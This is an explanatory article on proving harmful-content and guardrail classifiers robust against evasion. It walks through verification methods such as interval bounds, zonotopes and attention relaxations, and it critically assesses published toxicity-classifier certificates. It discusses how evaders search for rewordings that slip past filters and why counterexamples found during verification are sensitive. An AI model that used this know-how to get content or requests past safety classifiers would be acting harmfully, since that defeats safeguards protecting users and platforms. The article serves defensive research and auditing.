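# Provable robustness of harmful-content classifiers and the disclosure of their flaws

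## What does a harmful-content classifier do, and what would proving it robust mean?

A harmful-content classifier is a computer model that scores content for illegality, hate, toxicity or danger and flags it when the score exceeds a set threshold. Social networks, newspapers with comment sections and companies that run chatbots use these classifiers because people write far more than human moderators can read. Some people look for wordings and edits that the classifier scores too low, so that their material stays up or a chatbot helps them with something dangerous. Developers mostly respond by collecting the tricks they know of, testing the model on them and retraining it.

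Formal verification is a more ambitious approach, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement for every input in a defined range. Engineers have long applied it to hardware, software and network protocols, and more recently to neural networks. For a harmful-content classifier, researchers hope to prove that no alteration of a stated kind will get a given harmful item past it.

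### From a post to a decision

The best-known text classifier of this sort is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered for free since 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), and its users included the New York Times and Vox Media. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the API's last day. It is still the most studied example, and following one comment through a similar system shows the parts that matter.

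Suppose a reader of a news site types an insult under an article. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts every vector based on the others. The result is a single vector, called the representation, that encodes the whole comment. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three classifiers with this design. Their classifiers multiply each number in the representation by a learned weight, add up the results and a constant, and use an S-shaped function called the sigmoid to convert the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

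The site then applies its own rules. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a help page for the commenting software Talk, describes a default threshold of 0.8 on Perspective's toxicity score. If a comment scores above the threshold, the software warns the commenter and offers a chance to reword it. If the new version still scores above it, the software holds the comment for a moderator to decide.

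Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's score corresponds to no real-world quantity such as prevalence or severity, and that Jigsaw normalised it against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that a comment has an 80% chance of being toxic, or that it is 80% as bad as a comment could be. Researchers who used the tool often picked a threshold study by study without explaining the choice.

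### Three systems, three targets

Perspective scores new text, whereas a system that matches known illegal images can only recognise copies of images that people have already judged illegal. An organisation keeps a list of these images' perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints that stay nearly the same when someone slightly changes the image. A platform computes the fingerprint of each upload and looks for a close match on the list. The system typically errs by missing an altered copy whose fingerprint has changed too much, or by flagging an innocent picture whose fingerprint happens to be close to a listed one.

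A guardrail classifier screens what users send to a language model, what the model sends back, or both. Kezins and colleagues include designs ranging from rule-based frameworks such as NeMo Guardrails to trained filters such as Llama Guard and Constitutional Classifiers, the last of which are trained on data generated from written rules. A miss by a guardrail classifier has different consequences from a miss in a comment section, because the harm may lie in what the language model goes on to write.

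These systems also target different kinds of content, and "illegal", "hateful" and "harmful" do not mean the same thing. Whether a post is illegal is a legal judgment that depends on the country, the statute and often on facts missing from the text. When Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required platforms to remove clearly illegal content, platforms turned to automated systems to cope. A classifier's score can at best approximate what a court would decide.

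"Hateful" and the looser term "toxic" are both contested social categories. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and will probably drive somebody out of the conversation. Hate speech targets people for protected characteristics such as religion or ethnicity, so even a polite paragraph about an ethnic group can be hateful. A furious comment about a referee can be toxic without being hateful. The labels behind Perspective do not quite fit Jigsaw's definition. Hartmann and colleagues note that the definition requires both rudeness and a likely departure from the discussion, while the annotators' instructions required only one of the two.

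Ordinary readers do not agree either. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed to some extent about 85% of the comments they rated. Even when everyone agreed that a comment was toxic, they disagreed about whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult.

For a guardrail classifier, "harmful" usually means whatever is on the company's list of things its model must not help with, and the company can change that list at short notice. This matters for proofs because a proof starts from an item that somebody has already labelled harmful, and it doesn't establish that the label is correct.

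### Counting the errors

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, one of which builds on BERT, a fairly small language model. They tested the BERT classifier on 100 harmful and 100 benign items at two thresholds. The counts below follow from their published rates.

| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Benign, flagged | Benign, passed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
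| 0.48 | 86 | 14 | 6 | 94 | 86% | 93% |
| 0.13 | 100 | 0 | 59 | 41 | 100% | 63% |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, which is 86 of 100 at the higher threshold. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, which is 86 of 92. The other six flagged items are benign, so they are false positives. Lowering the threshold to 0.13 catches all 100 harmful items in the test but also flags 59 of the 100 benign ones.

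Precision also depends on the share of posts that are harmful, which in real traffic is rarely as high as half. Suppose one post in a hundred is harmful and the classifier's rates at 0.48 stay the same. Out of 10,000 posts, it would catch 86 of the 100 harmful ones and flag 594 of the 9,900 benign ones, so only about one flag in eight would be correct.

The perfect recall in the bottom row is somewhat suspect because Kezins and colleagues set the threshold of 0.13 by looking up the lowest score among the harmful test items, which guarantees that none of them falls below it. The table doesn't rule out that a reworded version of one of those items would score 0.05.

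### Evasion and robustness

Evasion is the deliberate search for such a version. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes evasion attacks as changes to an input at the time of use that leave it similar to the original but alter the model's prediction (NIST, 2025). It treats poisoning, which corrupts the training data, as a separate class. For harmful content, "similar" has to mean that the altered item keeps its meaning or its use, so changing a threat until it no longer reads as a threat does not count as evasion.

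The difficulty of the search depends on what the evader can see. With white-box access, a person has the model's weights and can calculate which changes would lower the score. NIST's definition also includes full knowledge of the rest of the system, including its training data. With black-box access, a person can only submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the ordinary interface. It also recognises a range of gray-box cases in between. Even a commenter whom Talk warns and invites to reword has a little black-box access, because they learn from the warning which side of the threshold their first version fell on.

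Robustness is the property that would make the search pointless. Write x for a harmful item, S(x) for a stated set of alterations of it (with x itself included), f for the classifier's score and τ for the threshold. The classifier is robust at x if

f(x′) > τ for every x′ in S(x).

How much this definition requires depends on the word "every" and on what S(x) contains. For text, S(x) might contain all versions of a sentence made by replacing words with synonyms from a fixed list. For images, it usually contains all pictures within a small distance of the original, measured pixel by pixel. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, defines robustness in those terms: the predicted class must not change anywhere inside that region. Sentences have no such natural distance, so researchers often define the region in a vector space instead, which raises the separate problem of whether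 the points in it correspond to real sentences.

The definition covers one item at a time. To describe a whole classifier, people usually report the share of regions or test items for which the proof succeeds. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) calls this the verification success rate. A classifier that flags everything satisfies the definition but is useless, so a robustness figure means little without the classifier's precision.

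A tester can draw some alterations from S(x) and check their scores, but even a short sentence has too many alterations to test them all. If each word in a 20-word sentence can stay or be replaced by one of five synonyms, there are 6 to the power of 20 versions, or about 3.7 million billion. Scoring them all at Perspective's peak rate of 500 million requests a day would take some 20,000 years. If any token may replace any other, *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible 20-token sequences at about 10 to the power of 90, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

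Sampling can also miss failures in very simple functions. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example of a function that returns its input unchanged, and the claim that its output is at least 1 whenever the input is within 0.1 of 1. Testing 1, 1.05 and 1.1 would reveal no failure, but the claim is false for 0.99.

Whether the classifier is robust on x depends on the lowest score anywhere in S(x). Testing gives only an upper bound on that minimum, since the worst alteration found so far may not be the worst there is. A proof gives a lower bound, a value that no alteration in S(x) can push the score below. If that bound is above τ, no alteration in S(x) can evade the classifier, even if the evader has the model's weights.

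### What a verifier returns

A verifier is a program that tries to establish such floors, usually by calculating with whole regions of inputs at once. It needs a specification, a precise statement of which inputs are covered and what the output must be. In the form Chen and colleagues use, if an input meets the input condition, its output must not fall into a set marked unsafe. For a harmful-content classifier, the input condition is membership of S(x), and the unsafe outputs are the scores at or below τ. If the verifier succeeds, it produces a certificate, a proof that the specification holds. Some methods give certificates that hold only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%.

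Verification programs return SAT ("satisfiable") or UNSAT ("unsatisfiable"), and newcomers tend to read these the wrong way round because the query describes a failure. In the annual competition for these programs, covered in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a specification file describes a counterexample, which here is an alteration in S(x) that scores at or below τ. SAT means that such an alteration exists and the classifier fails, while UNSAT means that none exists and the classifier is robust at x. In the textbook's example the answer is SAT, with 0.99 as the witness.

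A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it always determines whether the property holds. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of neural networks, describes how an incomplete verifier can answer "don't know" even though the property holds, because the bounds it uses safely enclose the true values but are too loose to settle the question. In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, which suggests that the field considers unsoundness much worse than incompleteness.

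Researchers accept "don't know" as an answer because complete verification can take too long. Li and colleagues note that it is NP-complete, which in practice means that the running time can increase sharply as networks grow. For larger models, researchers mostly use programs that are sound but incomplete. When such a program fails to prove a classifier robust, the classifier may have a real flaw, or the method may have been too weak to show that it has none.

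A SAT answer does not have this ambiguity, because the verifier has established that a point inside the specified region scores below the threshold. Both auditors and evaders would want to know about that point, so Kezins and colleagues recommend that anyone who verifies a deployed guardrail classifier treat the results as sensitive. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that even a successful certificate helps attackers, because it shows them where not to look. They would restrict certificates to people with trusted access to the model.

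When someone tries to prove that a harmful-content classifier keeps working after people alter the content, the proof may fail and produce a counterexample that reveals a weakness. Somebody then has to decide who gets to read about it, which raises the question of whether publishing a classifier's weaknesses helps auditors and researchers more than it helps evaders.

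## How does a verifier prove something about a text classifier?

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to calculate a lower bound on all the scores in S(x) at once. It replaces every number in the classifier's calculation with a range. A network small enough to check by hand shows how the method works and why it sometimes fails to prove true statements.

### Pushing ranges through a network

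Suppose two numbers, x1 and x2, encode a harmful comment. The permitted alterations can move x1 anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and x2 anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. The network calculates

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

z = 2h1 + h2 − 0.5

ReLU ("rectified linear unit") leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into zero. The sigmoid then turns z into a score that rises with z, so a threshold on the score is also a threshold on z. In this example, the classifier flags the comment when z is above 0.3, or a score of about 0.57.

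The verifier goes through the network in order:

1. The smallest possible value of x1 − x2 is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and the largest is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Both are positive, so ReLU changes nothing and h1 lies between 0.1 and 0.5.
2. In the same way, x1 + x2 lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and so does h2.
3. So z is at least 2 × 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.2, and at most 2 × 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.4.

The floor of 0.2 is below 0.3, so the verifier cannot certify the comment, even though no permitted alteration gets past the classifier. Neither ReLU has any effect within these ranges, so z is 3x1 − x2 − 0.5. Its lowest value, at x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.3, is 0.4, which is above 0.3.

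The floor of 0.2 is too low because it adds the smallest h1, which requires x2 to be 0.3, to the smallest h2, which requires x2 to be 0.1, and no single comment has both values of x2. The floor is still correct, and it would have been enough to prove that z stays above 0.1. Interval bound propagation is therefore sound, because the bounds it computes are always correct, but incomplete, because it can fail to prove a requirement that is true.

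Its great advantage is that it takes little more computation than running the network twice, once for the lower ends of the ranges and once for the upper ends. Developers can also make up for some of the looseness during training. Cullen and colleagues explain that people who use these methods add a term to the training objective that rewards tight bounds, so that crude ranges can still prove something about the finished network. A developer who wants a proof about an existing classifier trained in the ordinary way doesn't have this option.

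### Keeping track of what varies together

A more careful verifier records where each bit of uncertainty came from. It writes x1 as 0.5 + 0.1a and x2 as 0.2 + 0.1b, where a and b can each be anything from −1 to 1. Then

h1 = 0.3 + 0.1a − 0.1b

h2 = 0.7 + 0.1a + 0.1b

z = 0.8 + 0.3a − 0.1b

The lowest value of z is 0.4, the true minimum, which occurs when a = −1 and b = 1. The b terms in h1 and h2 have opposite signs, so they partly cancel. The intervals missed this because they could not represent that both terms contained the same b. Formulas like these describe a set of points called a zonotope, which in two dimensions is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel.

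Zonotopes stay exact as long as the network only adds numbers and multiplies them by fixed weights. They stop being exact when the input to a ReLU can be either positive or negative. If we widen the range of x2 to run from 0.1 to 0.5, x1 − x2 can be anything from −0.1 to 0.5. The graph of h1 then has a bend at zero, which no single formula of this kind can match.

A linear relaxation deals with the bend by trapping the graph between two straight lines. The upper line joins the graph's two end points. For the lower one, any line through zero with a slope α between 0 and 1 is valid, and the choice matters a good deal:

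| Slope α of the lower line | Floor under z |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 |

The true minimum is 0.3, so a requirement of z above 0.25 holds, but of these three slopes only 0.5 proves it. (Zonotope verifiers similarly use two parallel lines and add a new free quantity, like a and b, to cover the gap between them.) A real network has thousands of such slopes, and a verifier can adjust them all with the same kind of step-by-step optimisation that developers use to train networks. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 verification competition, does this.

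Cullen and colleagues note that linear relaxations typically give tighter bounds than intervals, but that intervals apply more generally. Both methods carry bounds through every layer, so they take more time and memory as the model gets larger.

### Exact search and why its cost explodes

A complete verifier splits the problem into cases instead of approximating the bend. In the widened example, either x1 is at least x2 and h1 is x1 − x2, or x1 is smaller and h1 is zero. Within each case z is a linear formula, so linear programming, a standard technique, can find its exact minimum. The minimum is 0.3 in both cases, so it is 0.3 overall.

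Branch and bound applies this idea selectively. The verifier first computes a floor quickly. If that floor isn't high enough, the verifier splits one ReLU into its two cases and computes a new floor for each. It drops any case whose floor is high enough and splits the others again. The search returns UNSAT when no cases remain, or SAT if it finds a real input that fails.

Satisfiability solvers turn the same problem into a list of logical constraints. The list describes the network, with an "either/or" for each ReLU, and includes the constraint that the output is a failure. The solver then checks whether any input satisfies the whole list. Casadio and colleagues used a solver of this type called Marabou, which builds on an algorithm for linear programming, and they describe their work as the first to use a complete solver of this type on language. NeuralSAT, which came second in the competition,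 uses another technique from logic solvers. When a combination of cases leads to a contradiction, the program records which cases caused it and skips every other combination that contains them.

The number of combinations to check doubles with each ReLU that could be either active or inactive, so ten of them give 1,024 cases. ACAS Xu, a well-known set of test networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, has only five inputs and 300 neurons per network. In the worst case, that means 2 to the power of 300 combinations, or about 10 to the power of 90. Good verifiers rule out nearly all of them without checking them one by one, but Kaulen and colleagues report that the original verification runs on these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

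There is also reason to think nobody will find a method that is always fast. One of the competition's benchmarks turns random logic puzzles into ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, each built so that a counterexample exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do. This is the reasoning behind the NP-completeness result mentioned earlier.

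The benchmark can also be used to check verifiers for bugs, since its answers are known in advance. A bug in the code can make a verifier's results wrong even if the method it implements is sound. Another benchmark contains only networks with a deliberately hidden counterexample, so a verifier that answers UNSAT (no counterexample exists) has almost certainly made a mistake.

### From ranges of numbers to words

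So far the alterations have been ranges of numbers, but people who want to evade a text classifier change words and letters. The verifier can't check every possible text, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10^90 strings of 20 tokens. It therefore needs a description of S(x) that it can calculate with.

One approach is to draw a region around the vectors that the model assigns to a word's allowed substitutes, so that a proof about the region covers all of them. Chen and colleagues first train the embedding layer, which assigns the vectors, so that related words lie close together, and then freeze it. For a given sentence, they place a box of radius ε around every word's vector and search for the largest ε at which the proof still succeeds. They then measure δ, the greatest distance from any of the relevant words to one of its substitutes. If δ is no larger than ε, the certificate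 covers every combination of substitutes.

Casadio and colleagues apply the same idea to whole sentences. They generate misspellings and paraphrases of a sentence, convert each into a single vector, and put a box around the vectors. They rotate the box to fit the vectors more tightly, because precisely calculating a shape that fits even better is infeasible in a space with many dimensions.

Some points in a region of vectors may correspond to no text. These points do not make a certificate wrong, but a single one can cause the proof to fail. A separate difficulty is determining how a region of vectors relates to meaning.

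The other approach starts from an explicit list of substitutions. In 2019, Robin Jia and colleagues published proofs that let every word in a text be replaced from a list of similar words, and Po-Sen Huang and colleagues published proofs that covered both synonyms and changed characters. Both groups used interval bound propagation and included the bound in the training objective. The verifier computes one range per word from that word's list and passes all the ranges through the network together, so the work increases with the length of the text rather than the number of combinations. But their networks were small and of kinds common before transformers, the design that almost all current language models use.

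### Why attention loosens the bounds

Transformers posed a new problem for verifiers because they use attention, an operation that lets each token's vector take in information from the others. The model calculates a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every token. To get a score, it multiplies one token's query by another's key, number by number, and adds the products. The softmax function converts a token's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the token's output is the average of the values, using those weights.

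In the small network above, every uncertain number was multiplied by a fixed weight. In attention, uncertain numbers multiply each other. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues worked out how to bound this in 2020. As Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, explain, the 2020 method puts a flat plane above the curved surface of each product and another below it. If q lies between q_min and q_max, and k between k_min and k_max, the upper plane is

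qk ≤ k_max·q + q_min·k − q_min·k_max

The gap between the plane and the true product is (q − q_min)(k_max − k). At worst, it equals the width of q's range times the width of k's range. If both ranges run from 0 to 2, the plane is 2q, so at q = 2 and k = 0 the upper bound is 4, while the true product is 0.

This formula explains much of what goes wrong in deeper models. The output bounds of one layer are the input ranges of the next. If they are twice as wide as they should be, the worst gap in each product of the next layer is four times as large. Each layer also computes many products. For a text of 20 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, a single layer performs 20 × 20 × 512 = 204,800 multiplications between queries and keys, then multiplies the uncertain attention weights by the uncertain values.

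Gregory Bonaert and colleagues applied zonotopes to transformers in 2021, the approach Chen and colleagues build on. More recent work has returned to planes. A second upper plane fits the other side of the surface, and the lower of the two planes at each point is a better bound than either alone. But this bound has a crease, and the number of planes to track would multiply with each operation. Liu and colleagues noticed that the lower of two numbers A and B equals A − ReLU(A − B). This turns the crease into an ordinary ReLU bend, for which good relaxations with an adjustable slope already exist. A slope of 0 gives the 2020 plane, and a slope of 1 gives the second plane.

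They compared this with the 2020 method on ten sentiment classifiers, with 140 tasks each, by measuring how far one word's vector could move before the proof failed. The results differed little with one layer, but with six layers the new method certified distances that were, in the best case, 3.6 times as large. This pattern fits the idea that slack accumulates with depth. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, developed two other adjustable bounds for the same products and found that these bounds' advantage also grew with depth.

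*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) examines how much of this looseness a better verifier could remove. It studies a single attention head, one of the parallel copies of the attention operation within a layer. The difficulty comes from multiplying a varying query by a varying key, not from softmax. If the scores range freely within intervals and the values are fixed, sorting the values is enough to find the exact worst case. But when the query and key vectors range over boxes, finding the worst case is NP-hard with just two tokens. Once the scores can move by a moderate amount, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee an answer accurate to within 1/200 of the output's range, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that P and NP differ.

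At this step, the problem is easy if the substitutions are listed, but hard if they are replaced by a box drawn around them. Write s for a word's score and h for its value in the direction of interest. The head's output is then the sum of h·e^s over all the words, divided by the sum of e^s. The output exceeds some number λ exactly when the sum of (h − λ)·e^s is positive. If the query word stays fixed, each term depends on one word only. The algorithm can therefore pick the worst substitute for each word separately, adjust λ until the largest sum is zero, and repeat this for each candidate query word. For the earlier 20-word sentence with its 3.7 million billion versions, the algorithm needs only about 700 scores to find the exact worst one.

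This works only for one head that reads the words directly. After the first layer, every vector mixes information from the whole sentence, so each position no longer has its own list of candidates.

Ataei also compared bounds on the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. A method that treats the scores and the values jointly gave tighter bounds than standard linear relaxations on every head, usually by a factor of 4 to 20. The standard methods bound one operation at a time and add up the separate worst cases, even if no single input can produce them all, just as x2 cannot be 0.1 and 0.3 at once.

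### How large a model can a verifier handle?

The recent work on text covers quite different amounts of a model:

| Work | What the proof covers | Size | What may vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaulen and colleagues (the safeNLP benchmark) | A classifier that takes finished sentence vectors as its input | 2 layers, about 4,000 parameters | The sentence vector, within a box around reworded versions |
| Liu and colleagues | A whole transformer classifier, from the word vectors to the label | Up to 6 layers; also TinyBERT, a compact model with 4 layers | The vector of one word |
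| Chen and colleagues | A whole transformer classifier, from the word vectors to the label | Up to 10 transformer blocks | The vector of every word |
| Ataei | One attention head of GPT-2 small | 1 of 144 heads at a time | The vectors that the head reads |

The six-layer model of Liu and colleagues has about 9 million weights in its layers, judging by its published dimensions. Guardrail classifiers that companies build from language models can have billions.

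Only one of the 25 benchmarks in the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, dealt with text. That benchmark, safeNLP, has two networks. One recognises people asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises requests for medical advice. The proof doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, the separate language model that produces the sentence vectors. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) schedules the 2026 results for July 24–25 in Lisbon, but the 2025 report appears to be the latest in print.

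The competition also included much larger image networks, the largest with 138 million parameters, so the number of parameters is not the only thing that matters. That network has no attention layers, and some of its tasks let only one pixel change. The two image classifiers with attention had 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The team that proposed them kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. For each network, the team also left out the images that a basic linear relaxation could settle.

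Researchers also simplify the transformers they verify. A standard transformer divides each vector by a measure of its own spread, which adds another operation on uncertain numbers. Liu and colleagues used a version without that division, and the image classifiers in the competition used a different normalisation that amounts to fixed weights once training is over. A proof about such a simplified model does not apply to the standard version.

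Experiments by Chen and colleagues show most clearly what happens near the limit. They trained transformers to predict from a short description whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and tried to prove on 50 sentences that swapping gendered words would not change the answer. The models with 8 and 10 blocks were both 88% accurate, but the proof succeeded for 90% of the sentences with 8 blocks and 12% with 10. Chen and colleagues suggest that the deeper model may be less fair, or that the two extra blocks may have made the bounds too loose for the proof to succeed. They treat every unproved sentence as a failure, which is cautious if the goal is a guarantee, but it means that a low certified share does not measure how easily people could fool the model. The difficulty with depth is also a major reason why researchers who want guarantees for bigger models often use random sampling,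 which treats the model as a black box and needs no bounds on its layers.

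## What has been proved about toxicity classifiers?

Two research groups have tried to prove properties of classifiers for toxic or hateful text. Deep networks are hard to verify, so Chen and colleagues trained a transformer small enough to verify in full, from the word vectors to the label, while Kezins and colleagues used models of up to 8 billion parameters but verified only the last layer. Neither group showed that a classifier in use today resists evasion.

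### A whole classifier on a small scale

Besides their salary models, Chen and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier by the same recipe. They took a public list of swear words and slurs, many of them deliberately misspelled, and paired its entries with each other and with unrelated words. Pre-training then adjusted the word vectors to reduce a penalty that depends on the distance d between the two words in a pair:

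related pair: 20d

unrelated pair: 0.5 − d, or 0 if d is more than 0.5

Two words 0.1 apart therefore incur a penalty of 2 if they are related and 0.4 if they aren't, so training mainly pulls related toxic words together. In the paper's examples, related toxic words ended up 0.001 to 0.004 apart and unrelated pairs 0.06 to 0.30 apart, measured on the coordinate where the two vectors differ most. After a further round with ordinary synonyms, the team froze the vectors and trained the classifier on comments that annotators had labelled neutral, offensive or hateful. Offensive and hateful comments both counted as toxic.

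The classifier has three transformer blocks, and each of its word vectors holds 8 numbers, compared with 768 in standard BERT. The published dimensions imply only about two thousand weights outside the table of word vectors. Chen and colleagues say larger models overfitted because explicit words make the task easy. They left BERT out because they considered it intractable to verify.

The small model was 95% accurate. The largest provable radius for each of 50 sentences ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0063, in a space where coordinates run from −0.84 to 0.87. Half of the sentences passed the same test as before, with a radius of at least δ, which here is the greatest distance from any of the toxic words to one of that word's 50 nearest neighbours.

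That 50% is the share of all the sentences, toxic and neutral, for which the classifier's prediction provably stays the same, not the share of toxic comments that provably stay flagged. According to the paper's appendix, half of the sentences came from each class, so about 25 were neutral, and a certificate for one of those shows that it stays unflagged. The 25 certified sentences could be all the toxic ones, all the neutral ones or any mixture. A toxic sentence that the classifier misses would also count if the classifier provably went on missing it. The sentences are described as held out in the captions, but according to the appendix they came from the training data.

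The figure is also sensitive to δ, which must have been about 0.0045, judging by the published radii. At 0.004, 35 of the 50 sentences would have passed, but at 0.005 only 12 would have. δ depends in turn on treating 50 neighbours of each word as its substitutes, and the number 50 is arbitrary.

In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues trained two more three-block classifiers on identical word vectors, one normally and one with extra copies of the toxic sentences with many words replaced by synonyms. Both were 91% accurate. No test sentences passed certification for the normally trained model, while 44% passed for the other. The team had chosen word vectors that would give the normally trained model a score of zero, so the size of the gain may not be typical. The result still suggests that a developer can make a classifier easier to certify without losing accuracy.

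### Is a near neighbour an equivalent?

The certificate depends on the assumption that words with nearby vectors mean roughly the same. Chen and colleagues list the 50 nearest neighbours of one common insult aimed at women. The closest is the padding token, a blank that fills up short texts. Another 26 are word fragments and 6 are punctuation marks or symbols. The remaining 17 are words or beginnings of words, including several insults but also "shy", "pack", "pick" and "mother". The team inspected the list by hand and judged most of it to be related to toxicity. This is more plausible for the fragments, many of which are pieces of swear words, than for "shy".

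These stray neighbours make the certificate stronger than is desirable. The vector for "shy" is 0.0027 away from the vector for the insult, well within the radius of about 0.0045 that a certified sentence needs. If the classifier flags a sentence that calls somebody by this insult, and the sentence is certified, the proof also establishes that the classifier flags the same sentence with "shy" or a blank in place of the insult. If the insult was the only toxic part of the sentence, the proof therefore establishes that the classifier gives a false positive.

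The word "gay" is a more serious case. Chen and colleagues include it among their toxic terms, and its vector lies 0.0033 from that of a vulgar insult. If a flagged sentence containing that insult passes the robustness check, the classifier must also flag the same sentence with "gay" in its place. A newspaper would not want its comment filter to have this property, whether or not it had been proved.

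The box covers only replacing one word with another at the same position, so it leaves out equivalent hateful paraphrases with a different word order or length. It also does little about insults missing from the list. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that experts have to curate such lists and update them over time.

They nonetheless claim that a certified model is guaranteed to keep detecting an insult after someone respells it to avoid a filter. Whether this follows depends on how the classifier processes a respelled word. The tokenizer has no entry for most such words, so it splits them into fragments. During pre-training, the team averaged the fragments' vectors into one, and the small distances they report between respelled insults are distances between these averages. But a transformer normally processes each fragment as a separate token. A sentence with a respelled word then usually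 has more tokens than the original, so a box around the original doesn't contain the respelled sentence, however close the average may be.

If the classifier also averages the fragments, the claim holds for any respelling whose average falls within the certified radius. Respellings that were on the list during pre-training plausibly do. Someone trying to get past the filter has good reason to use new respellings, which were not in any training pair and so end up near the others only if they happen to break into familiar fragments.

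### Verifying only the last layer

Kezins and colleagues start from the representation x, a vector of d numbers, and don't analyze the transformer. They look only at the weighted sum z = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + b that goes into the sigmoid.

Suppose that x can be anywhere in a box, so that each coordinate x_i lies between a lower limit l_i and an upper limit u_i. The aim is to find the lowest possible z. Each coordinate appears in exactly one term of the sum, so the terms can all take their lowest values at the same time. If w_i is positive, the term w_i·x_i is lowest at x_i = l_i. If w_i is negative, it is lowest at x_i = u_i. Adding up the lowest values gives

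z_min = Σ min(w_i·l_i, w_i·u_i) + b

The lowest score in the box is then the sigmoid of z_min. If that score is above the threshold, every point in the box scores above it. If not, the corner where z reaches z_min is a counterexample.

For example, suppose a representation has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, with weights of 2 and −1, and b = 0. x₁ ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 and x₂ from −1 to 0.2. The lowest value of 2x₁ is 1, at x₁ = 0.5, and the lowest value of −x₂ is −0.2, at x₂ = 0.2. So z_min is 0.8, which the sigmoid turns into a score of 0.69. At a threshold of 0.48, which Kezins and colleagues use for BERT, the verifier certifies the box and returns UNSAT. At 0.80, their threshold for Llama-3.1-8B, it returns SAT, with the corner (0.5, 0.2) as the witness.

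This is interval bound propagation on a single layer. Unlike in the earlier two-layer example, no input appears twice, so the result is exact, and the amount of computation grows only in proportion to d. Kezins and colleagues estimate that reproducing all their experiments, including training the three classifiers, would take about four hours of GPU time.

The guarantees apply to boxes in the representation space, and a box may not contain the altered versions of a particular harmful item. When somebody rewords a post, the transformer produces a new vector. Nobody has verified the transformer, so that vector may fall outside every box. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no guarantees about the transformer and call a full analysis an open problem.

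### Boxes, clusters and bell curves

The method therefore depends on which region counts as "harmful". Kezins and colleagues built theirs from examples, using BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, which they had trained as classifiers on AEGIS 2.0, a guardrail dataset. They ran 10,000 harmful items through each classifier. The items came from ToxiGen, a dataset that contains machine-generated hate speech, much of it implicit. Each item yields one representation, and the region has to enclose all 10,000 of these points.

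The simplest region is a single box, but a box with sides along the original axes can include a lot of empty space. Suppose the harmful points are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), which have z values of 0, 1 and 2 under the same weights as before. The upright box around them is a square that includes the corner (0, 2), where z is −2, although no harmful item is near it. Turning the box by 45 degrees lets it shrink to the line segment through the three points, which raises the floor to 0. Kezins and colleagues find the rotation with singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most. They rotate the weights in the same way, so the rotation introduces no error.

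They also tried several smaller boxes. They divided the items into clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points without needing the number of groups in advance, and gave each cluster its own rotated box.

The team tested whether the boxes capture harm in general by building them from 9,900 of the items and checking them against 100 other harmful items and 100 benign ones. A single box for GPT-2 contained 83% of the new harmful items, but Llama's contained only 23%. Using several boxes raised Llama's figure to at most 28%. Kezins and colleagues conclude that Llama, the larger model, has representations of harm that are spread over a wide area.

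Some of this is due to the number of dimensions. A new point falls outside the box if it exceeds the old extremes in even one direction, and with 9,900 points the chance of that is 2 in 9,901 for each direction. If the directions were independent, a box in 768 dimensions, the usual size for GPT-2, would contain about 86% of new points from the same source, and a box in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would contain about 44%. GPT-2's result is close to this prediction, but Llama's is well below it, so dispersal may explain the rest.

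GPT-2's box has the opposite problem, because it also contains many benign items. Its reported precision is 56%, which by the usual definition means that about 65 of the 100 benign test items lie inside. The paper's wording suggests a different definition, under which the number would be 44. An UNSAT result for this box would have proved that the classifier flags every benign item inside it. BERT's box has much higher precision, near 100%.

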